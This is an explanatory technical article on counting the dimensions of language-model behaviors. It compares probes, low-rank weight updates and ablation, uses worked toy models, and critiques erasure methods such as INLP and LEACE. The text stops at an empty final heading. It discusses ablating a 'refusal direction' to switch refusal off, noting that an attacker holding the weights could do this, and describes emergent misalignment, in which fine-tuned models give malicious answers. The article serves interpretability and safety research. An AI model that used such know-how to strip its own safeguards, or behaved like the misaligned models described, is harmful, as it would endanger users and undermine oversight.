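# Three meanings of "how many dimensions" for a language model's behavior: representation, weight update and causal control

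## Three questions behind "how many dimensions does a behavior have?"

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it computes. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Much interpretability research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers first applied it to concepts such as gender or sentiment, and now also apply it to behaviors, such as refusing a dangerous request or giving malicious advice. A common claim is that some behavior "is one direction". Whether that's true matters because a developer could monitor a single direction with one simple measurement, and an attacker who has the model's weights could delete it about as easily.

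"One direction" is a natural summary of at least three different findings. A researcher who trains a simple classifier on a model's activations may find that one direction is enough to detect the behavior. A researcher who fine-tunes the model with a rank-one update, the simplest possible change to its weights, may find that the behavior still appears. A researcher who deletes one direction from the activations while the model runs may find that the behavior disappears. All three can truthfully call the behavior one-dimensional, but they have counted different things, and you can't infer one count from another. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) bases the claim in its title on interventions. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, are among those who have induced broad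 misalignment with a rank-one adapter, which is a finding about weights.

### Vectors, directions and weight changes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. No layer overwrites that vector. Each layer takes it as input, computes something and adds the result back, so the vector that reaches the output is the token's original embedding plus everything the layers contributed. This running vector is the *residual stream*, and researchers who treat it as a channel that all layers share usually cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer performs two additions:

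x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Here Attn (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Below, h is a residual-stream vector at some layer and token, and d is its length. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba often used in misalignment studies, has 48 layers and a d of 5,120.

A *direction* is a vector v of length one in this d-dimensional space. The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. Several directions span a *subspace*, the set of all their linear combinations. The dimension of the subspace is the number of linearly independent directions among those that span it.

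Researchers mostly find directions in two ways, and both start from labeled examples, such as activations from prompts that a model refuses and from prompts that it answers. A *linear probe* is a classifier trained on those examples. In its usual logistic form, it predicts the probability of the label from an activation h as σ(w·h + b), where training picks the weights w and the offset b, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to detect whether an answer is correct. The *difference in means* requires no training. It is the average of the activations with the behavior minus the average of those without it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses an even quicker version, which takes the difference between the activations for just two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about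 hate.

Two standard interventions use a unit-length direction v to change an activation h while the model runs. *Additive steering* replaces h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. *Ablation*, or projection, replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which makes the component along v exactly zero. Steering changes every activation by the same amount, while the change from ablation depends on how much of v the activation contained. To ablate a subspace, one subtracts the components along a set of mutually perpendicular directions that span it.

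A probe's weights and a difference in means are different kinds of object, even though both are stored as d numbers, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If someone changes the units on one axis of activation space so that every value there becomes ten times larger, the difference in means grows tenfold along that axis, but the probe's weight there has to shrink to a tenth to keep the probe's readings the same. Whether a probe and a steering vector "point the same way" therefore depends on a choice of geometry that papers often leave unstated. Yao and colleagues see a similar conflation in the refusal work. When Arditi and colleagues add their difference-in-means vector, its length sets the size of the push, but when they ablate it, only its direction matters. Both operations are legitimate, but Yao and colleagues object that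 the joint conclusion, a single refusal direction, is stronger than either operation supports by itself.

The remaining terms concern weights. A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx, and its *rank* is the number of independent directions in which those outputs can vary. A rank-one matrix has the form baᵀ and outputs b multiplied by the number a·x. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, changes W to W + ΔW. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes W and trains only ΔW = BA. Because B has r columns and A has r rows, the rank of the change cannot exceed r. They wanted to save memory, and they guessed that the changes a new task requires have a low "intrinsic rank" anyway. LoRA is useful for counting dimensions because researchers can set r to 1 and test what the model can still learn.

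### Three definitions, and the rule each one needs

The *representational dimension* of a behavior is the number of activation directions that carry linearly readable information about it, under a stated counting rule. Experiments that measure it read activations without intervening on the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable criterion for "readable". For a given model, layer, feature and distribution of inputs, the layer represents the feature linearly if some linear map of its activation h, plus an offset, predicts the feature with an average loss of at most a tolerance ε.

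That settles whether one can read the behavior, but the number of directions depends mostly on the counting rule. For a yes/no label, a linear probe reduces h to one number, w·h, so the smallest number of directions a successful linear probe needs is always one. Any larger count comes from a different rule. Cho and colleagues confine the probe to subspaces of growing dimension and record where its accuracy peaks. Another option is the *linear guarding rank*, the smallest rank of an edit to the activations after which no linear classifier can recover the label. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) starts from a more demanding idea, a subspace that contains all of the information about a concept. There's no reason to expect these rules to agree, even on the same activations.

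The *update rank* is the rank of ΔW, the change to a weight matrix from the training that induced the behavior. To find a rank that suffices, researchers can use LoRA to cap the rank of ΔW at a chosen r before training, and look for the smallest r at which the behavior still appears. They can also train without a cap and then apply a singular value decomposition, which splits ΔW into rank-one pieces ordered by size. This gives the rank that training used, which may be far higher than necessary.

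Counting the pieces in a decomposition requires a cutoff, because exact rank counts tiny pieces the same as huge ones, and long training can leave small residues in many directions. For example, a change with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has an exact rank of four. But the largest piece accounts for 100 of the 103 units of squared size, about 97%, so under a rule of "enough pieces to reach 90%" its *effective rank* is one. Researchers also have to say which matrices they count. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights, while the standard recipe of Drake and Eberstadt adapts every linear layer. In an adapter that covers every linear layer of a large model, "rank one" means a separate rank-one change in each of hundreds of matrices, so the model as a whole changes in many directions.

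The *causal dimension* is the smallest number of directions that a specified operation must act on to switch the behavior on or off. O_S denotes an operation, such as ablation, on a subspace S. The causal dimension for switching a behavior off is the smallest k for which there is a k-dimensional S where O_S lowers the behavior's rate below a threshold τ. For switching it on, the rate must rise above a threshold instead, and the two dimensions may differ.

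"Operation" includes both whether the vector is added or ablated and where this is done. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer but ablate it at every layer, and in both cases they intervene at every token position. The threshold is of little use without a check on the rest of the output, because a model that produces gibberish also stops refusing.

A small causal dimension also doesn't mean that the mechanism occupies few dimensions. Cho and colleagues argue that successful steering shows that a direction is involved in producing the output, but not how many dimensions the mechanism occupies. To estimate that number, they use distributed alignment search, which learns a k-dimensional subspace such that swapping its contents between two examples flips the model's prediction. They repeat the search for a range of values of k.

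A good probe can't stand in for an intervention, because information can be present in an activation without the later layers using it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and say that the literature often conflates the two. Weight updates and interventions are also easy to confuse, because ablating v everywhere has the same effect as replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − vvᵀW. The difference between the two matrices has rank at most one, and Arditi and colleagues describe the procedure as a rank-one weight edit. But training didn't produce this edit, so it is evidence about causal dimension and doesn't show what rank of update would teach a model to refuse or to stop refusing.

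### A parallel in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already faced similar confusion. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, complained that studies of neural populations used different notions of dimensionality and lacked a common terminology. They distinguish *embedding dimensionality*, the number of straight axes needed to capture a given share of the activity's variance (commonly 80%), from *intrinsic dimensionality*, the number of independent variables needed to describe the activity. For example, if a population of neurons tracks the direction an animal's head is facing, its states may form a ring. One angle locates any point on the ring, so the intrinsic dimension is one, but a flat ring spans two axes and a warped ring spans three or more.

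Both numbers describe recorded activity, so they are two versions of the reading question and don't correspond to the three definitions above. The closer parallel is the same article's warning that being able to extract a variable from a brain area with a linear decoder is no a priori reason to think the brain relies on such a decoder.

### Refusal and emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence on dimension counts comes from two behaviors. One is *refusal*, in which a chat model turns down a request. Developers train models to follow harmless instructions and decline harmful ones, so refusal is common, easy to provoke and therefore convenient to study. Arditi and colleagues score it by string matching, counting an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is crude because an answer can avoid every stock phrase and still be incoherent or harmless.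 They therefore add a safety score, using Llama Guard 2, a classifier model from Meta, to label each answer safe or unsafe.

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then gave malicious answers, including praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, stresses a control experiment from the original study. The broad misbehavior largely went away when the same vulnerable code was presented as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Later studies use other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Many of them look for a *persona direction* or subspace,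 meaning activation directions that separate a model speaking as a harmful character from one speaking as a good one.

This misbehavior is too open-ended to detect by string matching. Researchers ask the fine-tuned model a fixed set of open questions, and a second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence minimum matters a lot in intervention studies because a strong enough push along an arbitrary direction can make a model's text incoherent, and without the minimum, some of that text would count as misaligned.

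Rates from different papers can't be compared directly, even when the thresholds are the same. Betley and colleagues report misaligned answers as a share of coherent answers, while Drake and Eberstadt divide by all answers. If a model gives 100 answers, and 60 are coherent and 6 of those 60 are misaligned, the rate is 10% by the first method and 6% by the second. The rate also depends on the questions and can depend on the judge. Nadaf notes that the judge in Nadaf's study used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a cutoff at 30 mostly counts how often the judge gave one particular score. Nadaf therefore mainly measures the gap between the average log-probability the model assigns to prewritten misaligned answers and the average it assigns to prewritten aligned answers to the same questions. This gap varies continuously, so it can detect shifts too small to change any judged answer.

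Experiments that try to prevent emergent misalignment must also track whether the model still learned its narrow task. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, consider the narrow behavior and the out-of-domain misalignment separately. An intervention that stopped the model from learning anything during fine-tuning would also reduce the rate of out-of-domain misalignment to zero, but that result wouldn't show how many dimensions the misalignment has.

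## A small worked model in which the three counts disagree

Three examples, using vectors with three or four entries and small enough to check by hand, prove that these counts can differ. The examples are artificial. In a real network, the triggers of a behavior would overlap and ordinary inputs would not all share one activation, so experiments are needed to measure how much the counts differ in trained models.

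### Reading the behavior

Suppose a behavior has triggers in three contexts, such as questions about medicine, money and driving. Inputs that trigger it in contexts 1, 2 and 3 have the activations e1 = (1, 0, 0), e2 = (0, 1, 0) and e3 = (0, 0, 1). Every other input has the activation (0, 0, 0). The behavior occurs when the largest coordinate exceeds 0.25.

One direction is enough to detect the triggers. A probe with weights (1, 1, 1) adds up the coordinates, which gives 1 for every trigger and 0 for everything else, so a cutoff at 0.5 classifies every input correctly. If the three contexts are equally common, the difference in means between triggers and other inputs is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which points in the same direction as the probe.

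Projecting out that direction subtracts (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) from e1 and leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The other two triggers leave the same numbers in a different order, and the three remainders add up to zero, so both classes have a mean of zero. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the logistic loss. The linear guarding rank is therefore one.

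This guarantee covers only average loss, so a score can still separate some of the contexts from other inputs. After the projection, the score −x1 (minus the first coordinate) is −2/3 in context 1, 1/3 in contexts 2 and 3, and 0 for other inputs. A cutoff at 0.1 still catches two of the three contexts with no false alarms. The theorem still holds because the large error in context 1 cancels the score's gains elsewhere. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the same warning about AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Here −x1 has an AUROC of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for an uninformative score.

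Yet e1, e2 and e3 are linearly independent, so the triggering activations span three dimensions. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, separate several quantities that researchers call "dimension", and their definitions give different answers here. Their sufficient linear dimension is the smallest number of directions that capture all the information the activation carries about the label. It's one in this model because the sum of the coordinates determines the label. Their guarding rank depends on which classifiers an edit has to defeat. To defeat every classifier, including nonlinear ones, a linear edit has to send all three triggers to zero, the same point as the other inputs. Such an edit erases the whole space, so its rank is three. Jin and colleagues also construct a case with a single underlying variable in which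 a rank-one edit defeats every classifier.

### Switching it on and off

Adding e1 to every activation turns the behavior on for every input. Ordinary inputs move from zero to (1, 0, 0), and the triggers become (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). All four activations produce the behavior. Inducing it therefore takes only one direction, and e2 or e3 would also work.

Ablation is much harder, because no single direction or pair of directions removes the behavior from all three contexts. Projecting out (1, 1, 1), the perfect direction for reading, leaves each trigger with a largest coordinate of 2/3, so the behavior still fires in all three. Projecting out e1 stops the behavior in context 1 but leaves the other two contexts unchanged.

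To prove this, let P be the matrix that projects onto the k-dimensional subspace to be ablated. Ablation turns eᵢ into (I − P)eᵢ, whose i-th coordinate is 1 − Pᵢᵢ, where Pᵢᵢ is the i-th entry on the diagonal of P. The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is its *trace*, and the trace of a projection equals the dimension of the subspace. (If v1, …, vk are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then P = v1v1ᵀ + … + vkvkᵀ, and each term has a trace equal to the squared length of its vector, which is 1.) Hence:

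(1 − P11) + (1 − P22) + (1 − P33) = 3 − k

These three numbers average (3 − k)/3, so at least one context keeps at least that much in its own coordinate. That is 2/3 for k = 1 and 1/3 for k = 2. Both exceed 0.25, so ablation needs k = 3, which removes the entire activation. The bound for k = 2 can't be improved, because removing the two dimensions perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) turns every trigger into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which still fires.

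The same argument works for m contexts with activations e1, …, em and a threshold t between 0 and 1. To silence every context, 1 − Pᵢᵢ must be at most t for each i. Adding up these m conditions gives m − k ≤ mt, or:

k ≥ m(1 − t)

With 100 contexts and a threshold of 0.25, ablation takes at least 75 directions, while a probe still needs one. Raising the threshold to t = 0.9 lowers the ablation minimum to ten. Rounding m(1 − t) up always gives enough directions, because the Schur–Horn theorem guarantees a projection I − P whose diagonal entries are all equal, and no other entry in such a matrix can be larger than those on the diagonal. The trace bound also appears in work on filling in missing matrix entries. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) defines the coherence of a subspace, which measures how closely the subspace lines up with the coordinate axes, and notes that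 coherence is never below 1. For the subspace that an ablation leaves behind, this inequality is the trace bound.

### Why subtraction needs only one direction

If we subtract (1, 1, 1) from every activation, e1 becomes (0, −1, −1), and the other triggers change in the same way. Ordinary inputs become (−1, −1, −1). Nothing fires, so subtracting along one direction is enough to switch the behavior off, even though projecting out the same direction failed to do so.

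Projection can remove only (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) from e1, while a researcher who subtracts can choose the amount. Subtracting 0.75 times (1, 1, 1) or more silences every trigger because it makes the component along that direction negative. Subtracting the difference in means at its natural length isn't enough, since that has the same effect on the triggers as projection. The difference has to be multiplied by at least 2.25.

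Projecting out a direction sets an activation's component along it to zero, which makes sense only if zero is a neutral value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that typical activations often lie far from zero, and that a behavior's usual level isn't "none". If we add (1, 1, 1) to every activation in the small model and raise the threshold to 1.25, the same inputs fire as before, and e1 becomes (2, 1, 1). Projecting out (1, 1, 1) still leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), but this is now well below the threshold. Ablation therefore needs one direction instead of three, because the projection also deletes the offset that all activations shared.

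Marshall and colleagues propose an edit that avoids this problem. It sets the component along the difference in means to its average value on inputs without the behavior, then adds a chosen multiple α of the difference in means. In the three-context model, the behavior persists at α = 0 and disappears once α is −1.25 or lower, wherever the origin lies. Overshooting also helped in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. By their derivation, α = 0 should produce no refusal and α = 1 should produce refusal, but they got the most reliable control at −0.5 and 1.5.

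Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest dimension of a subspace that reliably induces the behavior when added and suppresses it when ablated. Arditi and colleagues likewise choose their refusal vector by testing each candidate both ways. By Wang, Miehling and colleagues' definition, the three-context model has dimension three, but a researcher who tested only addition would report one. The difference in means would pass the addition test, since it lifts ordinary inputs to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but would fail the ablation test in every context. So refusal in a model can respond to an added vector and still persist when that vector's direction is ablated.

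### A weight update in the same model

We add weights to the model by having a linear layer produce the activation. The layer's input x has four entries. The first three mark the trigger, if there is one, and the fourth is always 1. The activation is Wx, where the matrix W copies the first three entries of x.

Let c = (0, 0, 0, 1) and b = (1, 1, 1). Since c·x is 1 for every input, the update ΔW = e1cᵀ adds e1 to every activation and switches the behavior on everywhere. The update ΔW = −bcᵀ subtracts b from every activation and switches the behavior off everywhere. Both updates have rank one. The weight edit equivalent to ablating b, −(1/3)bbᵀW, also has rank one, but the behavior persists in all three contexts.

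| What one counts in the three-context model | Count |
|---|---|
| Directions a perfect linear probe needs | 1 |
| Directions to project out before the class means coincide | 1 |
| Dimensions the triggering activations span | 3 |
| Directions to add to switch the behavior on | 1 |
| Directions to subtract to switch it off | 1 |
| Directions to project out to switch it off | 3 |
| Rank of a weight update that switches it on or off | 1 |

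### A rank-one update that changes activations in three directions

So far, a rank-one update has moved every activation along the same line. This is no longer true once the layer's output passes through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a layer copies its input and then applies a ReLU. For the inputs (1, −2, −2), (−2, 1, −2) and (−2, −2, 1), its outputs are e1, e2 and e3. The entries of each input sum to −3, so the update ΔW = −(1/3)bbᵀ, again with b = (1, 1, 1), adds b to all three vectors before the ReLU. The first vector becomes (2, −1, −1), and its output changes from (1, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0), a difference of e1. The other two outputs likewise change by e2 and e3.

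Comparing the two models just before the ReLU therefore gives one direction of change, while comparing them just after it gives three. Ignoring small components would not lower the second count, because the three changes are perpendicular and equally long. Their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is a poor summary, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 to each. The construction extends to any number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, each with a 1 in a different position and −2 everywhere else, the rank-one update bbᵀ/(3 − 2·1000) changes the activations in 1,000 independent directions.

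These inputs are hand-picked, but nonlinear layers raise rank quite generally. *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski, 2026) studies m input vectors passed through a layer of ReLU neurons with random weights. The angle between any two vectors is at least θ, and no two point in nearly opposite directions. Roughly m/θ neurons are enough to make the m outputs linearly independent with high probability, however few dimensions the inputs occupied. The theorem covers activations, not the changes made by an update, and some of the independent directions may be extremely weak. Guaranteeing that none is too weak takes on the order of m/θ³ neurons under the paper's bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

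### A rank-three update that matters in one direction

The mismatch can also go the other way. Suppose a layer outputs zero for every input, and ΔW is the 3 × 3 identity matrix I, so the updated layer copies its input. The behavior fires when the first coordinate of the output exceeds 0.25. The update has rank three, and the inputs that now trigger the behavior produce activations that span all three dimensions. But the behavior depends only on the first coordinate. Replacing ΔW with the rank-one matrix e1e1ᵀ would trigger the behavior on exactly the same inputs, and projecting out e1 switches it off.

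Effective rank doesn't fix this. All three singular values of I are 1, so a rule of "enough pieces to reach 90%" still gives three. The rule can even leave out the piece that matters. If ΔW multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the other two by 10, the squared singular values are 1, 100 and 100. The two large pieces make up 200 of the total 201, so the effective rank is two, but keeping only those pieces drops the change to the first coordinate and removes the behavior entirely.

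### What can be inferred from one count to another

The constructions above prove that no formula can convert one of these counts into another. For each model, the three counts are the number of dimensions its triggering activations span, the rank of an update that switches the behavior on, and the number of directions one must project out to switch it off. In that order, they are 1, 1 and 1 for the first construction with a single context; 3, 1 and 3 for the same construction with three contexts; and 3, 3 and 1 for the identity update. For each count, two of these models have the same value but differ in both other counts. A linear probe needs one direction in all three models.

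Some inequalities do hold within a single linear layer. By the definition of rank, the changes that an update of rank r makes to the layer's output span at most r dimensions, whatever the inputs. So if the changes at that layer's output span five dimensions, and nothing earlier in the model has changed, the update has a rank of at least five.

If a behavior depends on the layer's output only through k directions, projecting any update onto those directions leaves the behavior unchanged, so the behavior never needs an update of rank higher than k. Removing the r directions spanned by the columns of ΔW from the outputs of the updated and original layers makes the two agree exactly. This removes the behavior that the update induced only if the original model, with the same directions removed, doesn't show it either.

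These guarantees don't hold past a nonlinear function, as the ReLU example shows, and they weaken even in a purely linear network if training updates several layers. If two layers each copy their input, and training adds e1e1ᵀ to one and e2e2ᵀ to the other, each update has rank one, but the combined map changes by e1e1ᵀ + e2e2ᵀ, which has rank two. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proves more generally that if each of L linear layers receives an update of rank at most R, the combined map changes by a matrix of rank at most RL. Under mild conditions, suitable updates can produce any change up to that rank. Rank-one updates to each layer in a stack of 48 linear layers could therefore change its output in 48 independent directions.

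## Evidence from reading activations: probes, erasure and variance

Researchers can't see how a trained model's activations were built, so they must choose a rule for counting dimensions from labeled samples. Some erase one direction after another until a probe fails. Others compute the smallest edit that makes every linear probe fail, or count the principal components that hold most of the variance. On the same data, one rule can give 12 dimensions and another 240. Much of the evidence concerns gender in word vectors, grammar or motion in videos, because researchers developed these methods on those topics before anyone applied them to misaligned models.

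### Erasing directions until a probe fails

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) as a way to strip sensitive information, such as gender, from text representations. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.
2. Project out the classifier's weight vector, or all of its weight vectors if there are several classes.
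3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common label.

After one projection, a new classifier can often still recover the label, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the projection until a new classifier no longer can. The dimension count is the number of directions removed by that point.

In their main test, Ravfogel and colleagues used 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A small nonlinear network still reached 85%, which INLP isn't designed to prevent. The researchers concluded that the gender subspace is spanned by ["dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions"](Ravfogel and colleagues).

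The labels in this test make that conclusion doubtful. Ravfogel and colleagues picked the words by their position along a single direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Each label therefore depends on one number and can't need dozens of directions. Other directions correlate with that one across the vocabulary, and INLP kept finding them.

### Why a yes/no label needs at most one direction

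The three-context model used a theorem from *LEACE* that no linear predictor beats a constant guess when the class means are equal. The converse is also true, so this property, called linear guardedness, holds exactly when the means are equal.

Let Z be the label (1 or 0), p the share of ones, and μ1 and μ0 the average activations of the two classes. If μ1 and μ0 are equal, no linear predictor of Z can achieve a lower average convex loss than the best constant prediction. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every activation with its class mean cannot increase a linear predictor's average loss. When the means are equal, this replacement makes all inputs identical, so the predictor gives the same output for each one.

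To see that equal means are also necessary, start with a logistic probe that ignores the activation h and always predicts p. The slope of its average loss with respect to the weights is:

E[(p − Z)h] = p(1 − p)(μ0 − μ1)

If the means differ, this slope isn't zero, and moving the weights slightly in the direction μ1 − μ0 lowers the loss. The constant guess is therefore not the best linear predictor.

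An edit that replaces h with Ph + b changes the difference in means from μ1 − μ0 to P(μ1 − μ0). To make the means equal, P only has to send one vector to zero, and projecting out μ1 − μ0 does that. The linear guarding rank of a yes/no label is therefore one, or zero if the means were already equal. For k classes, the differences among the means span at most k − 1 dimensions, so removing k − 1 directions is enough.

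This argument applies whatever the label is, including refusal, misalignment and whether a prompt contains the letter q. Finding that erasing one direction makes linear probes for a behavior fail therefore tells a researcher nothing about how the model organizes that behavior, because the theorem guarantees the result.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already proposed projecting out the difference in means, which they called *mean projection*. On the gender task, one mean projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 INLP projections. They attribute the difference to INLP's classifier, a support vector machine, which picks its direction from the points nearest the boundary between the classes. Removing that direction can leave the class means far apart.

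Similarities between word vectors agreed better with human ratings after INLP than after mean projection, with correlations of 0.489 and 0.373. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by following mean projection with random projections, so on this measure, removing the "gender directions" from INLP's extra rounds helped no more than removing random directions.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that this guarantee covers only the data used to fit the edit, and only the population as a whole. In tests with four vision models on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, the LEACE edit left one attribute linearly readable among photographs that shared the same value of the other. Guarding a label within each of m subgroups requires making m differences in means zero, which can take m directions. In the three-context model, for example, guarding the label within each context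 takes three directions.

### One variable, two erasures

Jin and colleagues prove that INLP's count can change even when the label and the information about it stay the same. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, and let the label be 1 when S is at least zero. The activation is:

X = (S + aN, N)

The number a sets how much of N is added to the first coordinate. Subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S exactly, so the two coordinates together contain the same information for any value of a.

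With a = 0, the activation is (S, N). The probe finds the direction (1, 0). Erasing that direction leaves only N, so the count is one.

With a = 1, the activation is (S + N, N), and a least-squares probe finds the direction (1, −1), which recovers S. Projecting out that direction subtracts (S/2, −S/2) and leaves (S/2 + N, S/2 + N). Each coordinate is now half of S + 2N, which has a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with S. The sign of S + 2N predicts the label correctly about 65% of the time, so a second probe succeeds along (1, 1). Erasing that direction too leaves nothing, so this method counts two dimensions even though one variable generates the label.

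The first erasure removed half of S from the first coordinate and added half of S to the second, which had contained only N. This happened because INLP removes the component along the probe's direction, (1, −1), while the class means differ along (1, 0). Mean projection removes the component along (1, 0), which erases S in one step and leaves (0, N).

The LEACE edit also finishes in one step and changes the activation less. It rescales the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, projects out the difference in means of the rescaled data, and then undoes the rescaling. In this example, that amounts to reading S along (1, −1) and subtracting it along (1, 0), which leaves (N, N). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection.

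Of the quantities that Jin and colleagues distinguish, only the two that depend on the erasure procedure change with a:

| Quantity | What it counts | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Underlying variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Directions that capture all the activation's information about the label | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-covariance rank | For a yes/no label, directions along which the class means differ | 1 | 1 |
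| Linear guarding rank | Rank of the smallest edit that hides the label | 1 | 1 |
| Iterative erasure count | Rounds of erasure before the probe fails | 1 | 2 |
| Cumulative edit rank | Rank of all the erasures combined | 1 | 2 |

The count is two for every nonzero a, however small, if the probe has unlimited data and stops only when nothing is left. The discrepancy can also be much larger than one. In another of their constructions, the activation has eight dimensions and the target needs two. INLP's count stayed at two when they rotated the coordinates, but it was eight in all 50 trials when they stretched some directions up to three times as much as others.

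Rotating the activations leaves the count unchanged, but stretching them can change it, because projection depends on which directions are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues prove that the count is invariant if the rule for measuring lengths and angles changes along with the coordinates. Suppose a positive-definite matrix G, fixed before any erasure, defines the squared length of a probe w as wᵀGw. If the activations, written as rows, change from X to XA, then G must change to AᵀGA. The probe and any penalty on its weights must transform to match. Each round of erasure in one coordinate system then corresponds to the same round in the other, so the counts agree.

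The covariance matrix of the activations transforms in this way. Using it as G in the a = 1 example turns the first erasure into the LEACE edit, so the count is one. But Jin and colleagues don't claim that covariance is the correct choice. Any matrix that transforms by this rule gives an invariant count, and two such matrices can give different counts. Common methods for stabilizing a covariance estimate from limited data generally break the invariance.

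Jin and colleagues accept the argument that a network has only one set of coordinates, the one it was trained with, and that its geometry is worth studying, as long as researchers state the geometry as part of what they measured. A count of 40 dimensions is then the result of applying a procedure to these particular coordinates.

### Tens of directions in video models

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, by Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), is the main target of this critique. They studied encoders, including Meta's V-JEPA 2, which turn a video into activations. They trained linear probes to predict a ball's direction of motion and whether a clip showed a physically possible event. They then repeatedly erased each probe's directions from the activations and retrained the probe, until its performance fell to chance.

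About a third of the way through the network, the possible/impossible distinction took roughly 20 directions and motion direction took 40 to 50, rising to up to 80 near the output. Joseph and colleagues concluded that the models spread motion over many dimensions and lack the compact variables of a physics engine. However, a different rule in the same paper, which stacks the weights of probes trained at different positions in the frame, gives motion direction 136 dimensions at layer 8 of the Large model and 400 in its last four layers.

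Jin and colleagues ran the published procedure on artificial data where they knew the answer. The target was an angle, represented by its sine and cosine, and two nuisance variables leaked into those coordinates by an amount a, as before. The activations had four dimensions, and each round erased two directions. With 4,000 samples, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs at both a = 0 and a = 0.25. At a = 0.5 and above, every run took at least two rounds.

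At a = 1 the average was 5.75 rounds, even with a cap of eight. Counting two directions per round would give more than 11 directions in a four-dimensional space. The count can exceed four because the published procedure applies its projections one after another without making the erased directions perpendicular to the earlier ones, so a later projection can bring back something an earlier one removed.

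Small samples also inflate the count. With 500 samples, 45% of runs passed a second round even at a = 0. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues used activations with 1,024 entries and a label that depended on one of them. When they estimated the mean projection from 100 samples, a new probe still reached an AUROC of 0.88 after the projection. With 8,000 samples, it reached 0.57, and projecting out the true direction lowered it to 0.50. Joseph and colleagues' dataset of constant-speed motion has 392 videos, and the activations of V-JEPA 2 Large also have 1,024 entries, so estimation error may account for some of the directions they found.

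The choice of coordinates also affects erasure in real activations. Jin and colleagues probed V-JEPA 2's activations for photographs to detect whether a hand was touching an object. Before erasure, the probe's AUROC was 0.822 in both the original coordinates and coordinates stretched by a ratio of ten. After ten erasures, it averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the stretched ones. It was higher in the stretched coordinates in all 25 comparisons.

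Joseph and colleagues also ran a steering experiment, whose result doesn't depend on the count. They shifted the activations at layer 8 to make the decoded motion point toward a chosen angle. With a single probe direction, they missed by more than 80° on average, compared with 90° for random guessing. The error fell smoothly as they added directions, to less than 0.5° with all of them. Changing only the two-dimensional ring that the direction-sensitive neurons form did not steer the decoded motion successfully.

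Jin and colleagues accept this as evidence about the model's own coordinates. The full set of probe directions can set the decoded angle, but a single direction can't. However, the erasure count doesn't show that motion direction intrinsically has 40 or 50 dimensions. The steering result doesn't show this either, since a smaller set of directions chosen by another method might work as well. It also can't establish how many of these dimensions the network itself uses, because the outcome was an angle decoded from activations.

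### What the extra directions do to a language model

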